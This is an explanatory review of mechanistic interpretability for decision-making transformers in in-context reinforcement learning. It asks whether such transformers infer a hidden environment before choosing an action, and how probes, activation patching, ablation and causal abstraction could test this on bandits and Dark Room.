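# Do decision-making transformers infer the environment before choosing an action? The mechanistic evidence

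## Transformers that learn to act in an unknown environment

In-context reinforcement learning is a trained neural network's ability to get better at an unfamiliar decision problem using only the record of what has happened in it so far. Reinforcement learning means finding out by trial and error which actions earn reward. This normally changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In the in-context case, the weights stay fixed after training and only the input grows. After each move, the latest state, action and reward join the history (or context) that the network receives before its next move. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the gain in performance from a longer history "in-context improvement".

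Most recent work uses the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and the models are no longer small. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained one with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks, including robot manipulation, building climate control and driving, and held out 46 more. Given up to 2,500 recorded steps of expert behaviour on a new task as its history, the model reached between 78% and 102% of the expert's score in four of the ten domains. These scores show that the network adapts, but not how it gets from the history to the action.

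### Bandits, mazes and what is hidden in them

The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest decision problem in which the player must learn about the environment. The player chooses from a fixed set of actions, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward from a distribution the player cannot see. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used bandits with five arms. They drew each arm's average reward uniformly between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

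Suppose that in such a bandit, arm 4 has given an average reward of 0.7 over thirty pulls, while arm 2 has given 0.9 on its only pull. Arm 4's true average is almost certainly close to 0.7, but arm 2's could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1. Pulling arm 2 again may yield less reward than pulling arm 4, but it would reveal more about that arm's average. This is the tradeoff between exploring and exploiting. Here, the hidden environment θ is the list of the five arms' true averages.

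A Markov decision process adds states. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a rule for rewards, and a starting point. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A standard small example is Dark Room, which *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ran on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent starts each episode in the centre and has 20 moves, each a single step or a pause. Its input includes its coordinates but not the goal's location. It receives a reward of 1 when it stands on the goal and 0 on any other cell.

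In Dark Room, θ is the goal's location, one of 81 cells. Each unrewarded cell rules out one candidate, and a single reward identifies the goal. An episode's twenty moves can reach at most twenty new cells, too few to search the whole room, so an efficient agent has to use its history of earlier episodes.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the full state. The full state combines the ordinary state, such as the agent's position, with the identity of the environment, meaning its reward and transition rules. The ordinary state is visible and changes from step to step. The rules stay the same over a series of episodes, and the agent observes only their effects.

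### The parts of a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one for each token. In a language model a token is a piece of text, but here it is usually one step of experience. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple layout for bandits. The sequence begins with a fixed start token, and each token after it combines one action with the reward that followed. A linear map turns every token into a longer vector, and the model then adds a marker of the token's position in the sequence.

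From then on, each position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer in the network's stack reads from the stream and adds its result to it. Layer 9 can therefore use what layer 2 wrote, unless a layer in between cancels it.

Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. From the vector h at each position the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and then updates position i by

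h_i ← h_i + Σ_j w_ij v_j, where the weights w_ij are the softmax over j of q_i · k_j / √d.

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Position i therefore takes in the most information from the positions whose keys best match its query. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, another linear map and a softmax turn the final vector into a probability for each action.

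A transformer playing a bandit could use attention to compute an arm's average reward. If the query at the last position matches the key of every token that records a pull of arm 3, and the values are the rewards, the attention weights spread evenly over those pulls and the weighted sum is the arm's average reward. Because the weights always add up to one, this sum doesn't preserve the number of pulls, so a network that also needs to track how uncertain the average is must get the count another way. This example illustrates what attention can do, and trained networks may well do something else.

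Most decision-making transformers use causal masking, which limits the sum over j to position i and the positions before it. The prediction after ten pulls therefore cannot use the eleventh, so one pass can train the network on every prefix of a history.

The position of the current state also matters because of the mask. The query token holds the current state, and the memory tokens hold past transitions. Polubarov and colleagues put the query token first, so every memory token can use the current state from the first layer onwards, and the model outputs the action at the last position. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) puts the current state last, so the earlier positions cannot use it when they compute anything about the environment. This order seems better suited to a network that infers the environment first, but it does not force the network to do so, since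 the last position can still do all the computation itself.

### Three ways to train them

**Decision pretraining** is the method of Lee and colleagues. They draw an environment at random, collect a history in it by some procedure (random moves will do), pick a query state and label it with the optimal action there. They can supply this label because they generated the environment and know θ. The network receives only the history and the query state. Training minimises

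−log M(a* | s, D_j), summed over every prefix D_j of the history,

where M is the probability that the network gives to the optimal action a* in query state s. The result is a decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT.

A history seldom settles θ completely, so similar histories turn up in training with different labels. The loss is lowest when the network's output matches the proportions in which those labels occur:

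P(a* | s, D) = Σ_θ P(θ | D) · π*_θ(a* | s).

Here P(θ | D) is the posterior, the probability of each environment given the history, and π*_θ is the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, in environment θ. If the history leaves a 60% chance that arm 2 is best and a 40% chance that arm 4 is, the ideal output assigns 0.6 to arm 2 and 0.4 to arm 4. Lee and colleagues proved that under idealised assumptions a DPT performs posterior sampling, which means drawing an environment from the posterior and taking the best action in it. But the formula describes only the output, which is a distribution over actions obtained by summing over the posterior.

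The method works well. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues gave the network histories of random wandering that had earned an average total reward of 1.1. The network earned 61.5 with goals that had not occurred in training.

**Algorithm distillation**, from Laskin and colleagues, replaces the optimal action with the action that a learning algorithm took. They run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many tasks and save its full training history on each, including its early mistakes. A causal transformer then learns to predict each action from everything before it. The history has to span several episodes, since otherwise it would contain no improvement to imitate. A comparison model trained only on expert behaviour did poorly on their bandit tasks.

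Lin and colleagues put both recipes into one framework. In decision pretraining, the label depends on the true environment and the current state, whereas in algorithm distillation it depends on the history and the current state, and θ has no further influence on it. A perfect imitator therefore needs only the information its source algorithm kept track of. Laskin and colleagues' sources included UCB, a bandit rule that keeps an average reward and a count for each arm, which comes close to an estimate of θ. They also included a deep Q-network, which learns how much reward to expect from each action and never builds a model of the transition rules. Transformers distilled from such different sources may well differ internally too.

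**Meta-reinforcement learning** needs no labels. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely copied version that uses a recurrent network, which processes one step at a time and carries a memory vector forward. Later versions use a transformer instead. The network keeps its memory across several episodes in one environment, then starts with a fresh memory in the next. Training adjusts the weights to maximise total reward across all the episodes in an environment, so it reinforces exploration to the extent that exploring leads to more reward later.

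On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, this network collected an average total reward of 83.5. Random play collected 49.9, and an approximation to the Gittins index, a classical Bayes-optimal method for a closely related problem, collected 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, less than the 463.7 collected by the Gittins approximation.

Duan and colleagues reason that the agent must act according to its belief about which environment it is in, because different environments call for different strategies. This seems right as a description of behaviour, but reward totals don't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to that belief. The training signal also doesn't specify how the network should update on new evidence, so *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats any such update as an emergent product of the objective.

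None of these recipes has a loss term for an estimate of the environment. Two of them score the network on its predicted actions, and meta-reinforcement learning scores it on reward. Designers who want an explicit estimate have to train the network to produce one. Beck and colleagues describe "task inference" methods for this, some of which add a second loss that trains part of the network to predict a known description of the task. According to *MATE* (2026), a paper on memory in such agents, separating task inference from action selection can make training more stable and the agent easier to interpret, but it usually requires extra losses, extra decoders or assumptions about the form of the posterior.

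An agent can also choose good actions without knowing all of θ. *OMGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer on business decisions such as setting a price when demand is unknown. In the simplest case, demand at price p is α − βp, revenue is p(α − βp), and the best price is α/(2β). The best price is 2.5 both when α = 10 and β = 2 and when α = 20 and β = 4. These two markets have the same training label, so the loss does not directly reward the network for telling them apart.

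Dark Room places a stricter demand on the network. A single label such as "left" fits many possible goals, but the network has to produce the correct label from every query state, and no two goals have the same correct labels in every state. Training on Dark Room therefore favours keeping the goal's location in some form, though it does not determine which form.

### Two steps or one

On the two-step account, a trained transformer first performs environment inference: from the history D it computes an estimate of θ, or a distribution over θ, and holds it in some set of internal activations z. It then performs action inference, combining z with the current state s to get an action. In symbols,

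z = f(D), then a = g(z, s).

The simplest alternative to inferring the environment first is a direct map from the data D and state s to an action, a = F(D, s), in which no stage of the computation represents the environment separately from the decision.

In Dark Room, a two-step network would find the rewarded transition in its history, write the goal's coordinates into z, compare them with the agent's position and step towards the goal. A direct network might instead look up earlier visits to the current cell, pick one that led to a reward soon afterwards, and repeat the move made on that visit. If the history contains such a visit, both networks can produce the same move.

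The contrast is much weaker in bandits, because there is no current state to combine with z, and a score for each arm that is good enough to choose by is already close to an estimate of θ.

Researchers differ on whether these networks infer the environment before acting. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis that early meta-reinforcement learning agents first identify the training task most like the present one, then act as if they were in that task. Wang and colleagues describe their model as a "direct and rich mapping" from history to actions. Theory does not settle the question. Beck and colleagues explain that an optimal policy can depend on the raw history or on a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the history about the hidden environment. The posterior is one such summary. Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler purely by its distribution over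 actions, so a network could meet their definition without representing θ anywhere.

The difference matters to anyone who has to check or repair such an agent. If the agent forms a separate estimate of its environment, they could read it out, compare it with the real environment and correct it before the agent acts on it. When an agent in Dark Room walks to the wrong corner, the estimate would help them tell whether the agent was wrong about the goal or chose a bad route.

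## What it would mean to infer the environment first, and how to test it

Editing an agent's estimate of the environment can correct its behavior only if the network holds such an estimate and acts on it. Good decisions don't show that it does either. The two-step account, in which the network infers the environment and then chooses an action, can be divided into four claims about the network's internals, each stronger than the last.

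### Four claims

The behavioural claim is only about outputs. Write π(a | D, s) for the probability that the network gives to action a after history D in state s. The claim is that

π(a | D, s) = ∫ K(a | s, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where p(θ | D) is the posterior and K is a rule for choosing actions when the environment is known. Chen and colleagues use the bandit version, which has no s. If K always picks the best action in θ, the formula describes posterior sampling, and if K is the policy that a demonstrator follows in θ, it describes imitation. K must not depend on D. Without that restriction anyone could set K equal to π, and every network would satisfy the formula.

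The claim that the posterior is readable means that a decoder can recover it from the intermediate representation z, even in environments not used to fit the decoder. The decoder is fitted to the posterior over θ rather than to θ itself because a history seldom determines θ.

The mediating claim is that the history affects the action only through z. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, state the equivalent condition for prediction tasks. For actions it becomes

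P(a | s, z, D) = P(a | s, z).

They also require z to stay the same whatever the query is. Without that requirement, the claim would be trivially true of every network, because the history can affect the action only through the final vector from which the network computes its output.

The claim that z is reusable means that the same z serves other queries, other goals and other outputs. The two earlier markets, with demand 10 − 2p and 20 − 4p, share a best price of 2.5. A network could store only that price in z and charge it, and z would then carry everything in the history that affects the action. But if the seller has only 5 units in stock, the best price stays at 2.5 in the first market and rises to 3.75 in the second. The network can't get both answers from a z that holds only 2.5, because that z is the same in both markets.

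A network can fail the behavioural claim and still infer the environment before acting. For example, it might give recent rewards too much weight, arrive at a biased estimate of θ, and base every action on that estimate. The invariance and martingale tests that Chen and colleagues ran on bandit transformers check for exact posterior sampling, so a transformer that fails them could still use a cruder two-step process.

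Philosophers have worked on the similar question of when an internal state represents something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three criteria: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The third criterion leads to a prediction. A two-step agent with a wrong estimate in Dark Room should walk efficiently to the same wrong cell from every starting point. A network that looks up a move separately for each cell would not be expected to make such consistent mistakes.

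### Two histories with the same best guess

An example small enough to work by hand shows that the behavioural claim implies little about the inside of a network. Two arms each give a reward of 1 (a win) or 0 (a loss). Their win probabilities, p₁ and p₂, are unknown, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In history A, the player has pulled arm 1 once and won. In history B, the player has pulled arm 2 once and lost.

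After the win in A, p₁ has density 2p₁. Since p₂ is still uniform, it falls below p₁ with probability p₁, so arm 1 is the better arm with probability ∫ 2p₁ · p₁ dp₁ = 2/3. After the loss in B, p₂ has density 2(1 − p₂), and p₁ exceeds it with probability 1 − p₂, so arm 1 is again the better arm with probability ∫ 2(1 − p₂)² dp₂ = 2/3.

| | History A: a win on arm 1 | History B: a loss on arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
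| Expected reward of arm 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Expected reward of arm 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability that arm 1 is better | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The same, after a further win on arm 1 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| The same, after a further loss on arm 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An ideal decision-pretrained transformer gives arm 1 a probability of 2/3 after either history, so it could have the same z in both cases and still predict that probability correctly. But then no decoder could recover the posterior from z, because arm 1's expected reward is 2/3 in A and 1/2 in B, and a decoder cannot get both values from the same vector.

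The difference matters one pull later. After a further win on arm 1, the probability that p₁ exceeds p₂ in history A is ∫ 3p₁² · p₁ dp₁ = 3/4. In history B, p₁ now has density 2p₁ and p₂ is below p₁ with probability 2p₁ − p₁², so the probability is ∫ 2p₁(2p₁ − p₁²) dp₁ = 5/6. An action predictor therefore has to distinguish the two histories after this pull, even if it didn't need to before.

A recurrent network must therefore store a difference between A and B that its current output doesn't show. Only the memory vector passes from one step to the next, so if A and B left identical vectors, the same further win would leave identical vectors again, and the network could not output 3/4 in one case and 5/6 in the other. Comparisons of recurrent agents with exact Bayesian ones, which check whether one can simulate the other's states, depend on this requirement. A transformer can reread the history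 instead. The original token is still in its input, and the next position can attend to that token's residual stream in an early layer, before any later layer has merged the two cases.

There is some reason to expect a compact summary anyway, because it saves space. Ten pulls of two such arms can produce 4¹⁰ different histories, about a million, but only 286 combinations of pulls and total reward per arm. For win-or-lose arms these totals are a sufficient statistic, as Chen and colleagues note, so a network that tracks them has all the information required to compute the posterior. But merging A with B also saves space, and the training loss at that step is the same either way.

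### Rival explanations

The closest alternative is the direct map. Mittal and colleagues describe a natural way for a transformer to implement one. The transformer compares the query with each example in the context and weights the examples by similarity. Attention has almost the same mathematical form as kernel regression, a classical method that predicts in this way.

A network might also cache action values, meaning estimates of the future reward that each action leads to. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to compute state values, repeats the update

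V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

which moves the value of state s towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) contains a proof that a linear transformer with suitable weights can carry out these updates on its context, one per step of generated reasoning. This shows that the mechanism is possible. The general case for it is in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025): agents improve on tasks very unlike their training tasks, so the forward pass probably runs some reinforcement learning process. But plenty of reinforcement learning algorithms never estimate θ, so this argument doesn't favour the two-step account in particular.

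Copying rewarded actions is a cruder rule. The network finds a reward in the history and repeats the action just before it. After history A, this rule picks arm 1, which is correct. History B contains no rewarded action to copy, so the rule gives no reason to prefer arm 1, but the behavioural claim requires a probability of 2/3 for that arm.

The last rival explanation applies mainly to algorithm distillation. A network could estimate from the history how far the recorded learner has progressed, for example from how scattered its recent choices are, and continue in the same way. Chen and colleagues' formula covers this case, with K as the source algorithm's policy at the corresponding stage of training. The hidden variable would then include the learner's progress as well as the environment, so a good fit to the formula would not show which of them the network had inferred. Swapping the two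 arms' rewards in the history while keeping the choices unchanged would help distinguish the two possibilities. A network that infers θ should change its preferred arm, while one that continues the learner's pattern of choices should mostly keep it.

A real network may combine these mechanisms or use one that fits none of the descriptions. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found a transformer whose strategy matched neither standard value learning nor standard planning with a model of the environment.

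### Decoding the posterior

A linear probe tests the claim that the posterior is readable from z. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on histories from many environments, records z each time, and fits a linear map from z to the posterior. The researcher then judges the probe by its score on environments left out of the fit.

A high score is ambiguous because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then trained the same kind of probe on a control task that gave each word type one random tag wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a high control score indicates that the probe is memorising. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

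A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real tags alone would have made the two probes look equally good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still defines selectivity this way.

Control tasks have critics, though. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best model for a control task is one that only memorises, so the control may not resemble the real task closely enough to be a fair baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high control score is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper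 suggested otherwise.

In Dark Room, this control can mislead. If z had a separate direction for each of the 81 possible goals, a linear probe could learn any random relabelling of the goals as easily as their true positions, so it would score poorly against the control even though z encoded the goal perfectly. Fitting the probe to predict row and column on 65 of the goals and testing it on the other 16 avoids this problem. A probe that has found real coordinates should also work on the held-out goals, whereas control labels for items absent from the training data can't be predicted better than chance, as Hewitt and Liang point out.

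Tests also need to control for history length. Posteriors narrow as evidence accumulates, and each token carries a marker of its position, so a probe that seems to detect the network's uncertainty could be detecting only the length of the history. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem. It used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run would recover the right answer. Because this happened more often for states early in the chain, it included two controls for position. One gave all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect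 separation. A similar control for decision-making transformers would shuffle posteriors among histories of equal length.

A probe can separate the hypotheses better on histories without a reward. If the agent has already found the goal in Dark Room, a probe could decode it from the rewarded token under almost any hypothesis. After the agent has visited 30 cells without a reward, each remaining cell has a posterior probability of 1/51 of being the goal, and a network that infers the environment should represent that distribution somewhere in z. A copier has nothing to store, and a cache of values that start at zero still contains only zeros, because updates without a reward don't change them. A direct map may check whether nearby cells are new, but it doesn't need a distribution over the whole room. If the network follows a learner's progress, the learner's stage should be easier to decode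 than the goal.

In bandits, the best test is to compare arms with the same expected reward but different uncertainty. An arm with one win and one loss has an expected reward of 1/2, the same as an untried arm, but its posterior is narrower. A list of average rewards would not include that difference.

Even a perfect probe result shows only that the information is present. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a representation loses nothing about the input, a strong enough probe can learn any task from it. Since the history determines the posterior, such a probe could recover the posterior from a representation that preserves the history, even if the network never computed it. The network may also not use the information the probe reads. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that moved through a grid with a key and a locked door.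 Probes recovered much of the task state, but editing highly decodable activations gave only limited control over the model's moves. In three of the failures, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. The grid was fully visible, so the agent had no hidden environment to infer, but the gap between readable and used information would be just as much of a problem in Dark Room.

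### Swapping z between histories

Activation patching tests whether the network uses z. Researchers save the network's activations on one input, run it on a second input while replacing some of the new activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). To test the two-step account, the two inputs should differ in both history and query.

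Number Dark Room's columns from left to right and its rows from bottom to top. The donor run has a history with the goal at (8, 5) and a query at (5, 5), so its best move is right. The receiving run has a history with the goal at (2, 2) and a query at (8, 2), so its best move is left. Now copy z from donor to receiver:

- If z carries the donor's goal, the patched network should move up, from (8, 2) towards (8, 5).
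- If z carries the donor's chosen action, or the action that earned a reward, the network should move right.
- If later layers work from the history directly, the patch should have little effect and the network should still move left.

If the query were fixed, transferring the goal and transferring the action would both produce the donor's move, so the result would not show which was transferred. Repeating the swap over many queries also makes a chance match less likely. Bandits have no current state to vary, so the closest substitute is to forbid the best arm and check whether the patched network picks the donor's second-best.

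The network would also move up, and so pass the test, if z held a full table of cached values for the donor's goal, with one value for each action in each cell. Distinguishing a table from a goal requires environments in which something else varies, such as a version of Dark Room where some rooms reverse the up and down controls. Suppose the receiving room has reversed controls, the donor room has normal ones, and the network keeps its estimate of the controls outside z. If z holds only the donor's goal, the patched network should press "down" to move up. If z holds the donor's value table, the network would press "up", because the values in the table already depend on the donor room's controls.

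The mediating claim also requires that the history affect the action only through z, which the swap alone doesn't show. A second experiment tests this by holding z fixed and changing the history. If the claim is correct, the action should not change. If it does, path patching can locate the other route. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, whereas path patching changes only what one component receives from another. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing a component that transmits a signal from one that only strengthens a signal that also travels directly.

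A successful patch is most informative about the mechanism when z is small and the query cannot have influenced it. Copying the activations of every memory token in every layer would transfer the whole history, so the action would match that history under any hypothesis. If the query comes last and attention is causal, activations at the memory tokens cannot depend on the query.

Negative patching results can mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits. Restoring one input has no effect if a later component needs both, and breaking one has no effect if either is enough. A network that stored copies of its estimate in several memory tokens would resemble the second circuit, and a researcher who replaced a single copy might wrongly conclude that the estimate had no role. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that patching can only reveal what differs between the chosen inputs.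 Patching between histories with different goals but identical controls, for example, gives no information about how the network represents the controls.

Positive results can also mislead, because the patched run combines one environment's z with another environment's tokens, a mixture that training never produced. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push the model outside its normal range. Results are therefore more trustworthy when they hold under several metrics and several kinds of swap.

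### Removing z, or the route to the history

Ablation removes a signal without replacing it with a meaningful one. The researcher can set z to zero or, slightly better, to its average over many histories. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero is not a special value in the network. If action inference depends on z, the agent should behave roughly as it does with no history, which in the two-arm example means choosing each arm half the time. If the network maps the history directly to an action, removing the supposed estimate should make little difference. Ablation distinguishes the other rival explanations poorly, because deleting cached values, a copied action or a measure of the learner's progress would also harm performance wherever the network relies on them.

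The damage from removing z can understate or overstate its role in representing the environment. Other components sometimes compensate when one is disabled, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they made up about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is usually still visible, but it understates the original component's contribution. Removing z can also cause damage unrelated to the environment if later layers work poorly with an unfamiliar vector. Removing a random set of directions of the same size gives a baseline for this unrelated damage.

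Attention masking blocks attention between chosen tokens without editing their activations directly. The researcher stops the query token from attending to the memory tokens from some layer onwards, and repeats this for each possible starting layer. If the query position has already gathered the estimate by layer 4, blocking that attention from layer 5 onwards should do little harm. A direct map or a copier that searches the history in its last layers should fail under the same block.

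But a network could finish inferring the environment at the memory tokens and have the query fetch the result late. Fang found something close to this in a transformer that cached intermediate computations in its memory tokens and read them at decision time. Late masking would disable such a network just as it disables a direct map. Masking shows when information reaches the query, but patching at the memory tokens is needed to tell whether that information was a raw record or a finished estimate.

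A designer can also build the restriction into the network before training. Mittal and colleagues did this by passing all information about the context through a small vector that does not depend on the query. Their network satisfies the mediating claim by design, so it shows what a two-step model can do but not what an ordinary transformer does.

### Matching the network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction turns the swapping experiment into a general test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm down as a set of variables with rules connecting them. For the two-step account, the rules are Z = f(D) and A = g(Z, S). The network implements the algorithm if every intervention on the network has the same effect, after translation, as the matching intervention on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues write this as

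τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The left side is the result of running the network L with intervention i and translating the outcome with τ. The right side is the result of translating i with ω and running the algorithm H with the translated intervention. The two sides must agree.

A network seldom stores a variable such as Z in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, both alike or both different. No grouping of neurons matched the expected algorithm, but rotating a layer's activation space revealed variables that did. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. It starts with a base run, with history D₁ and query s₁, and a source run with history D₂. It rotates both sets of activations, copies a few coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training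 adjusts the rotation to make the output match the algorithm's answer, g(f(D₂), s₁). Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of unseen pairs of runs for which the output matches. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general theory of the subject, uses this measure to quantify how closely a network approximates an algorithm.

Each rival explanation can have its own algorithm, in which Z is a table of values, a copied action or the learner's stage. Comparing the algorithms is useful only on pairs where they give different answers, such as those with reversed controls. If the network uses a direct map, no single set of coordinates should work across queries. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. The claim that Z is a mediator needs constructive abstraction, a stricter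 kind that assigns a separate part of the network to each variable.

The method's main weakness is the freedom to transform activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted nonlinear maps, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. Their assumptions are fairly mild: the possible inputs are countable, every layer preserves all information about the input, some activation in each layer can produce each output, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's structure. Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable, and then select activations that make the network give the required answer, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

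In their experiments, this happened with maps that can be learned in practice. On a task that requires naming the right person in a sentence, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. One model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps tracked the model's ability on the task much more closely. If the maps were unrestricted, the same test on a bandit or maze transformer could appear to confirm the two-step account and every rival account.

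Restricting the search to linear maps reduces the risk of a false finding but doesn't remove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that reveals a property of the input and one that changes the output. They constructed a variable through which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although gender doesn't determine verb number in English. A Dark Room network could easily have one direction that reveals the goal's column but that later layers don't use, and another that shifts the choice between left and right.

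They also found a more plausible case, in which a language model seemed to store the carried digit in two-digit addition. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace that seemed to hold this digit lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it for addition, though backup components could have hidden some of the loss. The same deletion would be a sensible check on any candidate z. Varying the query should also help, because a direction that only pushes the agent right will fail when the goal is up or left.

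Geiger and colleagues don't think the triviality result invalidates the method. They accept that a network may implement a great many algorithms under a minimal definition, but argue that a good explanation of the mechanism should also predict behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. The nonlinear maps did poorly by this standard, because their accuracy fell sharply when the training and test sentences contained different names. The equivalent test for decision-making transformers is to fit the map on goals in one half of the room and test it on goals in the other, or to fit it on one objective and test it on another, as with the seller whose stock runs short.

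## Recurrent agents compared with exact Bayesian agents

The claim that agents trained on many tasks carry out Bayesian updates internally comes from work on recurrent networks, not transformers. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on tasks simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution, then compared the networks' states with those of exact Bayesian agents. Recurrent networks suit this comparison because they store everything they keep from the past in one memory vector.

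### Why training should produce a Bayesian agent

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, supplied the theory, which is easiest to follow for prediction. Each training episode draws a hidden θ from a prior P(θ), for example the bias of a coin, and generates a sequence of observations τ from it. The network predicts each observation from the earlier ones and pays a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to what happened. Its expected loss is

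Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) · [−log π(τ)] = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ),

where π(τ) is the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence, and P(τ) is the probability of the sequence averaged over the prior. The penalty depends only on the sequence, so θ drops out of the right-hand side. That side is smallest when π equals P, and P predicts the next observation x_t by

P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) · P(x_t | θ, x_<t).

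Like an ideal decision-pretrained transformer, this Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior, but it averages forecasts instead of best actions. Averaging the loss over randomly sampled training episodes gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the expected loss. A flexible enough network trained for long enough should therefore come close to the Bayesian prediction, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the predicted probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), or 3/5 after two heads and a tail.

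The argument for actions is similar. Meta-reinforcement learning maximises average reward over tasks drawn from the prior, and the agent with the highest possible average is by definition Bayes-optimal. Unlike a posterior sampler, this agent also accounts for how useful the information from each pull will be for later pulls.

These results concern behaviour, but Ortega and colleagues also make a claim about the network's internal structure, that its memory vector acts as a sufficient statistic which the network updates with each observation. Part of this follows from the architecture, since the memory vector is the network's only record of the past. But a verbatim record of the history would also be a sufficient statistic. Ortega and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't favour the smallest sufficient statistic, and that networks trained from different random starting weights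 can end up with different internal states. How closely the memory resembles a posterior is therefore an empirical question.

### Simulating one agent with the other

Mikulik and colleagues used fourteen tasks, each lasting 20 steps. In ten, the network predicted the next draw from a coin, a three-sided die, or an exponential or Gaussian distribution with an unknown parameter. The other four were two-armed bandits with win-or-lose or Gaussian rewards. In all fourteen tasks, a few numbers summarise the posterior. A coin needs counts of heads and tails, each starting at 1 under the uniform prior, and a win-or-lose bandit needs similar counts of wins and losses for each arm. The exact Bayesian agent chose bandit arms by the Gittins index.

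The learned agents were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. Their memory held 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks.

To compare the insides of the two agents, the researchers borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a single map φ translates every state of the second machine into a state of the first, in such a way that the translated states follow the first machine's own transitions and give the same outputs. With continuous states this can hold only approximately, so they measured how far it fails:

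1. Give both agents the same inputs and record both states at every step. In the bandits, the trained network chose the arms and the Bayesian agent received the same actions and rewards.
2. Compress the network's memory to its main directions of variation, as many as there are numbers in the Bayesian state.
3. Train a small neural network φ on 500 episodes to map one agent's state to the other's.
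4. On 500 new episodes, measure the average squared error between the mapped state and the state the second agent was really in. This is the state dissimilarity.
5. Put the mapped state into the second agent, let it produce an output, and compare this with the first agent's output. This is the output dissimilarity.

They then repeated the procedure with the agents' roles reversed.

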